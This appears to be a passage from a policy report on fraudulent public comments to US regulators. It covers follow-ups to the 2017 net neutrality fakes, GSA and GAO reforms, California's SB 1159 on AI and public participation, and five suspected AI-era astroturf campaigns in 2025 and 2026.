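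Representative Gina Hinojosa, an Austin Democrat, asked the Travis County District Attorney to investigate. The office opened an inquiry and closed it a year and a half later without publishing any findings, according to BuzzFeed News. Hardcastle had also asked his local district attorney to investigate, and no result is public.

The Texas Tribune named LCX on 23 March 2017, about a month before comments began arriving at the FCC. LCX then supplied the broadband campaign and others, and settled six years after the Texas legislators first raised the alarm.

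In February 2018, South Carolina legislators received emails supporting Dominion Energy's bid for Scana, a struggling utility company. Bloomberg Law's *Faked Emails Favoring Dominion’s Scana Bid Spark State Probe* (2018) put the bid at $7.9 billion. Gary Simrill, the House majority leader, became suspicious when he received a form letter from a close friend, who said he knew nothing about it. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Consumer Energy Alliance confirmed it had written the template but said someone had abused its system.

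Both Simrill and the alliance asked for an investigation, and the attorney general's office referred the matter to the state police, according to FITSNews' *Investigation Underway Into Fake Emails Sent To SC Lawmakers*. The alliance had already found out-of-state email registrations and irregular internet addresses, and suggested that opponents might be responsible. Dominion called the emails a deliberate attempt to discredit its proposal, according to ABC Columbia's *Dominion on False Emails*. The later report that the alliance had hired Media Bridge, which brought in LCX, suggests a simpler explanation, that the emails came from the alliance's own campaign. The state police have published no result, and Dominion completed the purchase, according to Western Journal's *Dominion Energy completes buyout of South Carolina utility*.

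The federal inquiry was potentially the most serious because only prosecutors could bring the criminal charges that campaigners wanted. Two organisations told BuzzFeed News that the FBI had subpoenaed them on similar matters a few days after New York did (*Millions Of Comments About The FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Fake*). *DoJ Investigating Fraudulent Net Neutrality Comments* (Zeman, 2018) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation at the request of people whose names had been misused. The Justice Department subpoenaed Fluent on 13 December 2018.

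The Justice Department has announced no charges and has not said that it closed its inquiry. Fluent said in its annual report for 2021 that neither the department nor the District of Columbia's attorney general, who had subpoenaed it in 2020, had contacted it since it settled with New York. Its report for 2023 no longer listed either matter. Kaye, in *Fluent/telcos net neutrality investigation*, asked the US Attorney General's office for records in 2021 and learned that it had none matching the request, but the request covered only one office in the department. The usual five-year limit on federal prosecutions ran out in 2022 for comments filed in 2017, so charges over them are now very unlikely. Massachusetts and the District of Columbia both issued subpoenas in support of New York, and neither has announced a penalty of its own.

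An ordinary campaign therefore seems to carry a low risk. New York uncovered the fraud in the vendors' other campaigns because it was already investigating them over net neutrality. If the chance of a penalty is 5 percent, which may be too high an estimate, and faking a comment saves 25 cents, the penalty would have to exceed $5 per comment to deter the fraud. If the penalty came six years later, at 10 percent annual interest, it would have to exceed about $8.86 per comment, more than eleven times what Fluent paid.

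New York could already seek penalties of that size. Its consumer law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and the firms in the second round had used the names of thousands of New Yorkers. If a court counted each name as a violation, a thousand names could have led to a $5 million penalty, about what all six firms paid in total.

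## What agencies and legislatures changed

While New York pursued the vendors, agencies and legislators made changes of their own. GAO got agencies to describe their comment data more fully. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, rebuilt the site's comment form and later closed its channel for bulk filing. Congress investigated but passed no legislation. California enacted a law on AI and public participation in September 2026. Agencies still don't have to check that the person named on a comment sent it.

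| Date | Change | Months since May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Senate subcommittee reports on abuse of the comment process | 29 |
| February 2021 | GSA adds a CAPTCHA to Regulations.gov and starts vetting bulk filers | 45 |
| June 2021 | Administrative Conference issues its recommendation | 49 |
| September 2021 | GAO makes ten recommendations | 52 |
| September 2023 | The last agencies carry out GAO's recommendations | 76 |
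| May 2024 | House passes a bill on comment integrity, which dies in the Senate | 84 |
| August 2025 | GSA closes the bulk channel | 99 |
| September 2026 | GSA repairs its comment counter and California enacts SB 1159 | 112 |

### Ten recommendations about labels

In September 2021, GAO published its survey of presumed commenters and made one recommendation each to nine rule-writing agencies and GSA, asking them to fully describe the comment data they give the public, including its limitations. The FCC had never defined the data fields in its comment files, and neither it nor the agencies on Regulations.gov told people who downloaded the data what might be wrong with it.

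A researcher who doesn't know how agencies handle names and mass mailings could assume that the names on a docket belong to real people, or that a docket with 50,000 form letters received few comments.

GAO lists all ten recommendations as implemented. Most agencies complied by adding or expanding a web page. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Wage and Hour Division now state that they do not independently verify commenters' identities. In December 2022, GSA added an entry to the Regulations.gov help page with an email address for questions about any agency's practices, and GAO counted this towards its recommendations to the other agencies as well as to GSA. The last two agencies to finish, both in the Labor Department, reported back in September 2023.

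FCC Chairman Pai told two senators in July 2018 that the agency would rebuild its filing system to guard against abuse. The FCC took until April 2023 to release an update, which came with a data dictionary. The dictionary defines each field and shows whether the public can see it and whether the FCC verifies what commenters enter. GAO's summary of the update mentions no new barrier to automated filing.

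GAO did not recommend that agencies verify commenters' identities or that Congress require them to. Its recommendations would not have stopped any of the fake comments in 2017, but they do make it harder for a reporter or lobbyist to present a docket as a list of real citizens without ignoring a published warning.

### A CAPTCHA and a vetted bulk channel

GSA made a more practical change on 18 February 2021, when it launched a new version of Regulations.gov that it had been testing since July 2019. Anyone using the comment form then had to pass reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from automated software. GSA (2021) announced that only "real people" would get through. A CAPTCHA can stop a simple script, but it doesn't check names, so a lead generator's employee typing in strangers' details would pass.

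The new site also gave organisations an application programming interface (API) for filing comments in bulk, much as the FCC had in 2017. While the site was still in testing, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *New Regulations.gov API* warned that the API could reduce days of human work to a few lines of code.

GSA tried to avoid the FCC's experience by identifying who was submitting comments in bulk. Organisations had to give their name, address, phone number and tax ID, which a commercial identity service checked. GSA could then trace each comment sent through the API to an organisation. On the old site, it could not tell where comments came from. Its announcement of the change said that many had come from bots and that it didn't know which.

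GSA also made bulk filers certify that they had gathered comments lawfully and that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments came from real persons. They had to promise not to file their own comments under "fictitious or misappropriated identities". GSA could disable the access key of anyone who broke these terms.

The certification could have helped prosecutors. A false statement charge over fake comments raises the question of whether the comments could have influenced the rule. A false certification is simpler to prosecute, because its purpose is to get an access key, and GSA would presumably refuse the key to anyone who admitted to inventing commenters. But the certification is made only "to the best of the key holder's knowledge", so a trade group that had bought names through two intermediaries could sign it honestly.

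GSA limited each key to 500 requests an hour, which allows 12,000 comments a day, or 720,000 over a 60-day comment period. An organisation could get one additional key without a second validation. At that rate, a single key would have needed about 40 days to file the 475,482 comments that the FCC logged in one second in July 2017, and almost two years to file the broadband industry's 8.5 million. A big campaign would have had to register many organisations, and each registration would have left a record.

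These safeguards covered only Regulations.gov, so they did nothing for the FCC's dockets.

### The bulk channel closes

GSA ended the arrangement after four and a half years. In August 2025 it emailed the organisations that held keys to say it would stop accepting comments through the API, except for "approved use cases by federal agencies". 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder for The Public to Comment* first reported the email, and Common Dreams later quoted it. *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, records the change on 8 August and notes that people can still submit comments directly on the site.

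GSA has not explained the closure in any detail. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2026) complained in a January 2026 records request that it had seen no satisfactory explanation and no move to restore the tool. Public Citizen argued in *Trump Quietly Removes Public Comment Tool* that the closure made it much harder for individuals and small businesses to comment on proposals.

*Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026) announced a clumsier substitute for advocacy groups that use EveryAction, a software service for campaigning organisations. A supporter clicks a button to copy prewritten text, follows a link to Regulations.gov, and pastes and submits the comment there.

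This has some merit, because someone who goes through those steps has plainly agreed to comment, and that agreement was missing in 2017. But a group with a real mailing list will lose many supporters who don't complete the steps. A vendor that copies names was never likely to give GSA its tax ID, and it can hire people or software to fill in the public form, where GSA does not vet the filer and commenters may stay anonymous. California's Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee noted in 2026 that AI agents can browse websites, fill out forms and submit text without pausing for human review. The closure probably burdens honest campaigns more than dishonest ones, and GSA has lost the only channel in which it knew which organisation was responsible.

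### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference adopted its recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in June 2021, four months after the new Regulations.gov went live. Its recommendations are advisory, so agencies may ignore them.

The Conference advised agencies to use reliable software to find duplicates among mass comments, and accepted that an agency might post a single example of identical letters. For computer-generated comments, it suggested that agencies with their own filing systems consider a CAPTCHA or something similar, and that agencies flag or separately store the ones they can identify. Identifying them has become much harder since 2021, because a machine-written letter no longer has to resemble any other letter in the docket.

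The Conference's advice on false attribution has held up better. It recommended that agencies let people report comments falsely filed in their names and ask to have them removed or anonymised. The FCC had left such comments up in 2017. A removal procedure doesn't prevent forgery and depends on victims finding the comments, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how a comment was written.

### A counter that anyone could inflate

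In 2026 GSA dealt with a much smaller flaw in about two months. When someone attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the form asked whether the file held comments from more than one person or organisation. Anyone who answered yes could enter a number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public total. The question presumably existed so that a petition with 5,000 signatures would count as 5,000 comments.

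Marcum and Haddad tested the flaw on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. They published the flaw in July, and GSA removed the question from the form on 4 September. Marcum and Haddad dated the removal to within three hours using the Internet Archive's copies of the site's code, which included the question at 12:15 p.m. but not at 3:14 p.m. On 10 September, GSA also reworded the label on the count to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their post or the press coverage of it prompted the fix.

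GSA did not correct the old totals:

| Docket | Shown as received | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 |
| Office of Management and Budget grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 |
| Aviation safety order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 |

Marcum and Haddad found the last two when they checked whether anyone had used the loophole earlier. They compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. Most matched closely. They can't prove that anyone inflated the two odd totals, but they could think of no other explanation. An aircraft maintenance order is an unlikely target for a lobbying campaign, so somebody may just have been playing with the form or have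 made a typing mistake.

A large gap between comments received and comments posted doesn't prove that the total was inflated. For EPA's 2026 rule on which waters federal law protects, the listed totals are 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. Marcum and Haddad attribute the difference largely to how the agency posts mass mailings.

GSA fixed the problem quickly because it controlled the form and could delete one question without taking away anyone's right to comment, asking for anyone's identity, or waiting for Congress. Few other problems in this area are as easy to fix.

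### What Congress did

In October 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under its Republican chairman, Rob Portman, and its senior Democrat, Tom Carper, published a staff report on the comment process. It found that agencies' filing systems did not use CAPTCHAs or similar tools to keep out bots, and that most agencies had no proper way to handle complaints about comments filed under false identities. GSA fixed the first problem with a new site in February 2021, though it had been testing the site since before the report came out.

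No federal bill on fake public comments has become law. The one that got furthest, the Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024, would have required agencies to check that a human had submitted each electronic comment, and would have set rules for handling mass and computer-generated comments. The House passed it in May 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

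The 2024 bill mainly targeted bots. It would have made it harder for the student to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names, but verifying that a human submitted a comment doesn't establish that the name on it is theirs. The lead generators had plenty of people who could have passed that check.

### What California's SB 1159 does

California moved much faster once it had its own case. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026, after reports that an AI-powered platform had generated more than 20,000 comments to Southern California's air quality regulator in 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), the Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, the Assembly passed it 74 to 0, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, about fifteen months after the regulator's vote. It takes effect on 1 January 2027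 because it sets no effective date and isn't an urgency measure.

SB 1159 mostly adds one definition to seven state laws, which cover public records, legislative records, state and local open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast. In those laws, terms such as "person" and "member of the public" will not include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. Software acting on its own behalf therefore can't demand a record or a turn to speak, or file a comment that an agency has to consider.

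The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that no government agency treats AI as a person, and therefore called the bill's effect "not entirely clear."

The definition probably matters more for records requests than for comments. An agency can answer a thousand form letters with one paragraph, but each records request requires staff to search files, remove sensitive material and reply. Agencies normally have ten days to decide whether they hold records they must release. The Senate committee imagined an AI agent filing thousands of requests in an afternoon, each with the same legal force as a journalist's. SB 1159 gives agencies a reason to refuse such requests if no person is behind them.

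Software agents usually file things because a person told them to. The act protects people who use AI for their "own engagement" with government, including through assistive technology for people with disabilities, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but it sets no numerical limit.

A retired engineer who has a chatbot draft one letter about a refinery is clearly safe, while someone whose agent comments on every agenda item of every city council in the state is not. A reporter who uses AI to send the same records request to all 58 California counties is a harder case. Reporters have long sent such requests by hand, but it is hard to know whether an unfriendly county would call that use of AI ordinary.

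The act also lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires the makers of widely used generative systems to offer these tools for free. According to the Assembly committee, the tools detect audio, images and video that the maker's own system produced. They might help a council that suspects a cloned voice on its phone line, but they aren't designed for letters like those the air regulator received.

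### A ban without a penalty

The Senate's version of the bill contained only the definition and the legislature's reasons for it. In June 2026 the Assembly committee added the protection for people using AI themselves and a rule that a person may not "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The rule covers any governmental agency and isn't limited to the seven amended laws.

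It fills one of the gaps in the 2017 cases because it covers invented commenters as well as real ones. A filer who makes up a resident has falsely represented that a natural person submitted a comment. The state doesn't have to find a consumer or a defrauded client.

But the section applies only to people who use AI. A vendor that copies names from a stolen database and attaches them to a statement written by its own staff doesn't violate it, though the older laws would still apply. Most of the fake comments for repeal in 2017 were made roughly that way. The word-swapping software behind some of them would probably fall outside the act's definition of AI, which requires a system that infers from its input how to generate its output. If a chatbot writes the letter and an employee adds the stolen name, a court would have to decide whether the AI helped to make the false representation or only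 wrote the letter.

SB 1159 sets no penalty for breaking the ban, names no official to enforce it and gives victims no right to sue. It probably doesn't create a crime, since bills that create crimes normally impose a state-mandated local program, and the official digest lists none for this one. According to Citizen Portal, a senator asked who would be held responsible for a flood of messages sent by consultants or from abroad, and Cabaldon replied that the bill created no new enforcement duties. The Assembly added the ban later, but the final text creates no such duties either.

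Prosecutors may be able to get around this by using California's Unfair Competition Law, which a business violates when it breaches another statute. The law carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a marketing firm that used AI to fake 1,000 residents could in theory face $2.5 million. The case would be civil, like the one the San Diego District Attorney joined against LCX. This approach would not work against an individual who had no business, so a future student with a script would be in much the same position as the one in 2017. No court has yet considered any of this.

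### The argument over SB 1159

The supporters' best argument, made by the League of California Cities and the state's associations of counties, is that automated tools could overwhelm agencies and crowd out members of the public. Local governments have to respond to records requests and planning submissions whether or not a person cares about the answer, and small cities have few clerks to do it. Senator Christopher Cabaldon emphasized fraud more, saying "Public comment is not for sale in California" in a statement from his office.

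Oakland Privacy replied that officials had always dealt with bulk emails, long meetings and nuisance requests, and already had tools for them. The Public Records Act, for instance, lets an agency push back on a request that is too broad or burdensome. The group worried more that officials would gain a new way to dismiss speech they disliked, by saying "you're not human, you're an AI". The First Amendment Coalition added that the bill could deter journalists and academics from research that depends on sending the same request to many agencies.

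The June amendments partly address this by protecting people who admit to drafting a letter with AI, but they don't establish who decides whether a commenter is a machine. Officials have no prescribed way to check their suspicions, nor do people wrongly taken for machines have one to object, short of going to court. Even officials acting in good faith will have trouble telling people from machines without prying into who the commenters are.

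Oakland Privacy's objection therefore seems stronger against the definition than against the ban. The definition could lead officials to judge whether a speaker is human, while the ban makes it unlawful to lie about that. Investigators can check for such lies afterwards by calling the person named, and the ban does not affect honest anonymous speakers. California might have done better to pass only the ban, extend it to forgeries made without AI, and attach a fine.

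### Checking names without ending anonymity

Requiring commenters to prove their identity with a government login would stop most comments filed under stolen or invented names. It would also shut out whistleblowers and many people who have no account or don't trust the government with one, and it would invite a First Amendment challenge.

Confirming an email address is much less of a burden on commenters. The agency sends a link, and the comment counts only if someone clicks on it. If a vendor has copied a real address along with the name, the message goes to the victim, who can ignore it or complain. The vendor can get around this by pairing the stolen name with an inbox it controls. Too few comments in 2017 are known to have gone through the FCC's own email check to tell how well it would have worked.

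When comments are filed in bulk, an agency can ask the filer for proof of consent without asking it of individual commenters. Suppose a vendor delivers 100,000 comments with email addresses, and the agency writes to 200 of the people named and gets 20 replies. In GAO's survey, even at the agency with the fewest denials, 5 percent of respondents said they hadn't sent the comment, so some honest commenters may forget. If 5 percent is the normal rate, the chance of five or more denials among 20 honest replies is about 1 in 400. A vendor that had made up its consent records would probably get far more than five.

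The check has weaknesses. People who never commented are less likely to answer, and a vendor could supply addresses it controls, so the agency would also have to phone or send letters to some people. But 200 emails cost little to send, don't reveal anyone's name to the public, and test whether people consented, which no CAPTCHA can do.

Between 2021 and 2025, GSA vetted the organisations that filed comments in bulk and could trace what they filed, but it did not routinely audit the people they claimed to speak for. It no longer has any bulk filers.

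The Administrative Conference is again studying how agencies handle public comments. In April 2026 it sought a consultant for a project on processing them, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked the public for views on how agencies handle comments. Marcum and Paine released their dashboard of comment volumes two weeks later, partly to help people who want to respond. Any recommendation will again be advisory, so GSA would still have to decide whether to reopen the bulk channel and on what terms.

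## The first AI-assisted comment campaigns

The campaign that prompted California's SB 1159 may not have used AI. CiviClick, the company that sent the emails, sells AI writing tools but denies using them in that case, and nobody has proved otherwise. Since 2025, reporters have found signs of faked support in four other campaigns, two aimed at local or regional officials and two at federal agencies. The evidence that someone misused people's names is usually stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the messages.

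| Campaign | Messages | People who denied sending them | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California gas heaters, 2025 | More than 20,000 | 3 | Platform sells AI tools but denies using them here |
| Bay Area air rules, 2025 | Dozens | At least 10 | Platform advertises AI |
| North Carolina pipeline, 2025 | Hundreds | Constituents of two commissioners | Platform sells AI tools |
| Labor Department 401(k) rule, 2026 | Nearly 12,000 | 5, some through relatives | None |
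| Federal gun purchase form, 2026 | 2,072 | None so far | None |

### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have required manufacturers to raise the electric share of their heater sales to 30 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. They would also have added a fee to gas models, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs.

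The proposed rules drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Most items before the district's board draw fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick through public records requests and published its findings in February 2026. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the investigation. The district's spokeswoman would not comment on whether they had.

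The board had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by the campaign's count. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many objected to the cost. Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass, and nobody has shown that the emails changed two votes.

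### What the consultant and CiviClick say

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, where he said CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". He told the Los Angeles Times that the district had poorly explained the cost of its rules, and that he had hired CiviClick to inform residents and make it easy for them to write to the board.

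Klink did not say who paid or how much, and no evidence of who paid is public. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules, and is an obvious candidate for funder. But the firm has more than 100 clients, including other energy groups and the California Apartment Association.

Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described a labour-intensive operation in which the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates and generated more than 20,000 messages. That is about one message for every 25 people, which is believable for a list of people who have written to officials before. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds of outreach. A guarantee creates some of the same temptation as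 the per-name fees of 2017, because a vendor that falls short has a reason to pad the total, but it doesn't show that CiviClick did so.

Clevinger later denied to the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the campaign had used AI, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. According to the original investigation, it was unclear how the campaign used AI, but the headline on the reprint called the comments AI-generated. By June 2026, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported a widespread belief that AI agents had affected the vote. The district had examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and found them suspect, but it never concluded that AI wrote the emails.

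### Five replies from 172 people

The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

Those three denials are good evidence that somebody filed at least a few comments without permission, but they provide almost no evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone named, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of false comments would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

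The five people who replied were not a random sample either, because 97 percent of the 172 contacted never answered. Suppose all 172 had agreed to write but 5 percent had forgotten, which matches the lowest rate of denial GAO found at any agency in its survey. Eight or nine people would then sincerely deny sending anything, more than enough to account for the three denials. But if most of the 172 had never heard of CiviClick, many would have assumed that an email from an air regulator about a letter they never wrote was spam. The district might then have received the same five replies, so it was right to call the result inconclusive.

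Staff also found an email thanking Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages that appeared to come from different people shared one CiviClick address. Neither finding proves fraud, because a platform may send mail for many supporters from a single address, and a carelessly written template could produce the mistaken thanks.

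Phone calls and letters would give a better answer, and Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check. Groups that had supported the rules put the names online, on a site called Public Comment Search, so that residents could look for their own. The site's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* identifies a second large bulk submitter, the Sacramento firm Swing Strategies, so CiviClick was not the only company organising opposition. The search can find more victims but can't measure how common they are, because people who did write to the agency have little reason to report it.

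### No announced investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate. In March, 22 state and local elected officials made the same request and also sent it to the district attorneys of San Francisco, Alameda and Santa Clara counties, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*.

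Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one by early December. Prosecutors sometimes work in private for a long time, as in New York, where the attorney general had been investigating the net neutrality comments for six months before saying so. On their search site, the advocates offer to pass reports to "public officials investigating potentially fraudulent public comments", but they don't name any.

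A subpoena could probably settle the main question faster than another round of emails. If CiviClick contacted half a million people, it should have records showing who responded, when, and what text each person approved. Investigators in the 2017 case used similar business records to learn what vendors had done about consent.

### Ten forgeries in the Bay Area

The evidence of misused names is clearer in a much smaller campaign near San Francisco. In 2025 the Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the Bay Area Council, emailed members of the Bay Area Air District's board about pollution rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. An opinion piece in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram put the number of comments at "dozens".

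The San Francisco Chronicle contacted people named on the emails, and at least 10 said they had not agreed to send them. One, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his letter forged and said it felt as if someone were "cyberhacking" him. Ten false letters among dozens is too many to explain by forgetfulness. The reporters did better than the air district because they had far fewer names to check and got more answers.

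It is unclear what Speak4's software contributed. The platform offers AI features, but the coalition may not have used them, and a person could have written a few dozen short emails in a day. The denials also don't establish who added the names. The coalition, the platform or a supplier of contact lists could have been responsible, and a prosecutor would have to find out which of them knew.

### Agreeing with a cause

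The dispute in North Carolina was over what people had agreed to. Williams, a pipeline company, wanted to lay 24 miles of new pipe beside its existing Transco line in Forsyth County, which includes Winston-Salem. In 2025, the seven county commissioners received hundreds of near-identical emails supporting the project, according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*. When two commissioners wrote back, the supposed senders were puzzled and denied sending anything.

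The campaign used CiviClick, according to Carolina Political Review (2025). By one account, each sender had used a "landing page", a web page built for the campaign, and could check the draft before it went out. But Mike Atchie, who works in community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had engaged "groups" whose members opted in because they supported energy infrastructure. When pressed, he did not confirm that every sender had agreed to the specific message, which in some cases went out from their address more than once.

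If Atchie's account is right, some of these people may have ticked a box saying they supported reliable energy and then had letters they never saw sent in their names. Williams could honestly describe them as supporters, but the letters would still be falsely attributed, because supporting pipelines in general doesn't mean agreeing to write to a county board about one of them. An AI tool that can write a different letter for every name on a list makes this shortcut more tempting. But there is no sign that the campaign used one, and the near-identical wording suggests an ordinary template.

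### Dead people and 401(k) plans

In March 2026 the US Labor Department proposed a rule that would give employers more legal protection when they choose investments for 401(k) retirement plans, making it easier to offer private equity and other unconventional assets. The proposal drew more than 47,000 comments, about 43,000 of them form letters, according to *U.S. DOL’s 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026) by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that favours the rule. The firm counted about 12,000 form letters in support and 31,000 against, and described such letters as common in high-profile rulemakings.

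In August, Bloomberg examined the nearly 12,000 supportive comments and found some in the names of people who had died. Its reporters tried to reach dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or a relative said they had not sent the comment, according to a summary in Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). They also asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that backed the rule, and none said it knew who had run the campaign.

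The comments copied five templates word for word, which doesn't require AI, so this case is evidence only about names. The supportive comments gave no personal details except names, while the opposing ones also gave a city, state or email address. The vendors in 2017 also supplied addresses, which let BuzzFeed News match one list to a data breach. A name alone costs less and is harder to trace, and unless it is unusual, nobody can be sure whose it is.

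The campaign came nowhere near giving its side a majority of the comments. It may not have mattered much to the substance either, since Gibson Dunn counted 121 comments longer than 500 words in support of the rule and 101 against it. The department's lawyers are likely to answer these longer comments in detail. The final rule reached the White House for review on 5 November, according to *The Labor Department’s Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026).

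The US Department of Labor has had problems with fake comments before. In 2015 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in retirement advice, and the Wall Street Journal later had a research firm survey people named on comments criticising the rule. Of the 50 who responded, 20 said they had not posted the comments, according to *Fake News Hits Fiduciary Fight* (401(k) Specialist). In August 2020 three Democratic senators were still asking the labour secretary what he had done to prevent a repeat, according to *U.S. Sens. Tina Smith, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray Seek Answers* (Office of Senator Tina Smith, 2020).

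### Two thousand comments on a gun form

The fifth case shows how much an investigator can learn from the text of comments alone. In 2026 the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, proposed requiring transgender people to give their sex assigned at birth on the form for buying a gun, even if it conflicts with their identity documents. By 20 July, 5.1 percent of the comments supported the rule, and within 72 hours that share had risen to 54 percent.

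Kate Gray, a cybersecurity engineer in Las Vegas, noticed a pattern in the new comments, and the news site Assigned Media followed up. The Advocate's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* republished the results. Each comment opened with a phrase such as "I applaud" or "I back", then praised the rule with an adjective or two such as "common-sense", and sometimes ended by urging its adoption. A 60-line script matched 2,072 comments. Those and a handful of near matches made up 96 percent of all supportive comments. Kao had used the same kind of search pattern on the net neutrality docket in 2017.

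Assigned Media said it could not prove fraud, because real people might have used a random text generator supplied by a campaign group. The counts make that explanation less likely. Each opening phrase appeared between 145 and 150 times, which implies 14 openings. Assigned Media compared this to rolling dice, but with 2,072 random picks among 14 phrases, the rarest would typically appear around 130 times and the most common nearly 170. A program using the phrases in rotation would produce counts like those observed. A campaign website could also hand out phrases in rotation, but some visitors would leave without submitting anything, making the counts less even.

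So one program probably both wrote and filed the comments, but it is unclear whether the people named had agreed. Many of the more unusual names appear most prominently in online obituaries, but an obituary is often the only prominent page about a private person. Other names match living people, including an executive at a Texas bank and a software consultant in Seattle. Assigned Media had written to some of these people but had received no replies when it published.

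The campaign used a technique that predates modern AI and that Kao had exposed nine years earlier. A chatbot would have written 2,072 letters without such a regular pattern, so the campaign would have been much harder to detect. Whoever ran it either didn't know better or expected no consequences.

### The price of 8.5 million letters

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 150-word comment is about 200 tokens, so writing 8.5 million different comments, the number of fakes in the broadband industry's campaign, would take about 1.7 billion. At an assumed $1 per million tokens for a small model, the whole set would cost $1,700. At an assumed $25 for one of the best models, it would cost $42,500, or half a cent a comment. Instructions and the model's own reasoning would add to the cost, but even triple the higher figure would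 be about 1.5 cents a comment.

The industry paid about 49 cents a comment in 2017, and very little of that can have gone toward writing. One person could have written the template behind the 1.3 million letters Kao identified in an afternoon. Generating the text with AI therefore saves a campaign almost no money. It does make the letters harder to group by wording, but that helps the campaign only if someone checks for similar letters.

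Getting genuine consent was the expensive part of a comment campaign, and it still is. If CiviClick's figures are accurate, it contacted about 25 people for each message. At that rate, collecting 8.5 million genuine comments would mean contacting more than 200 million people, roughly four in five American adults, and it was probably harder to persuade people to support repealing net neutrality than to oppose a fee on water heaters. A vendor saves far more by skipping consent than by replacing human writers with AI. Even if skipping consent saves only 10 cents a comment, the lower of the two figures used earlier to test the penalties, that is 20 times the cost of the most expensive text.

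| Input | 2017 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Nearly free with templates | Nearly free, and different every time |
| Names | Old marketing lists and stolen records | The same |
| Consent | Expensive, so vendors faked it | Still expensive |
| Filing | Bulk uploads and scripts | Harder in bulk on Regulations.gov, easier with AI agents |

AI might eventually also make it cheaper to get people's consent. A chatbot could explain a proposal to thousands of people, ask for their views, and draft a letter for each to approve. These comments would be genuine. But the campaign would still have to get people's attention, which is what most advertising money pays for.

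### What AI agents add

There is no sign that any of the five campaigns used an AI agent, software that can browse websites and fill in forms on its own. Agents would mainly help with filing comments, which has taken more work on Regulations.gov since GSA closed the bulk filing channel.

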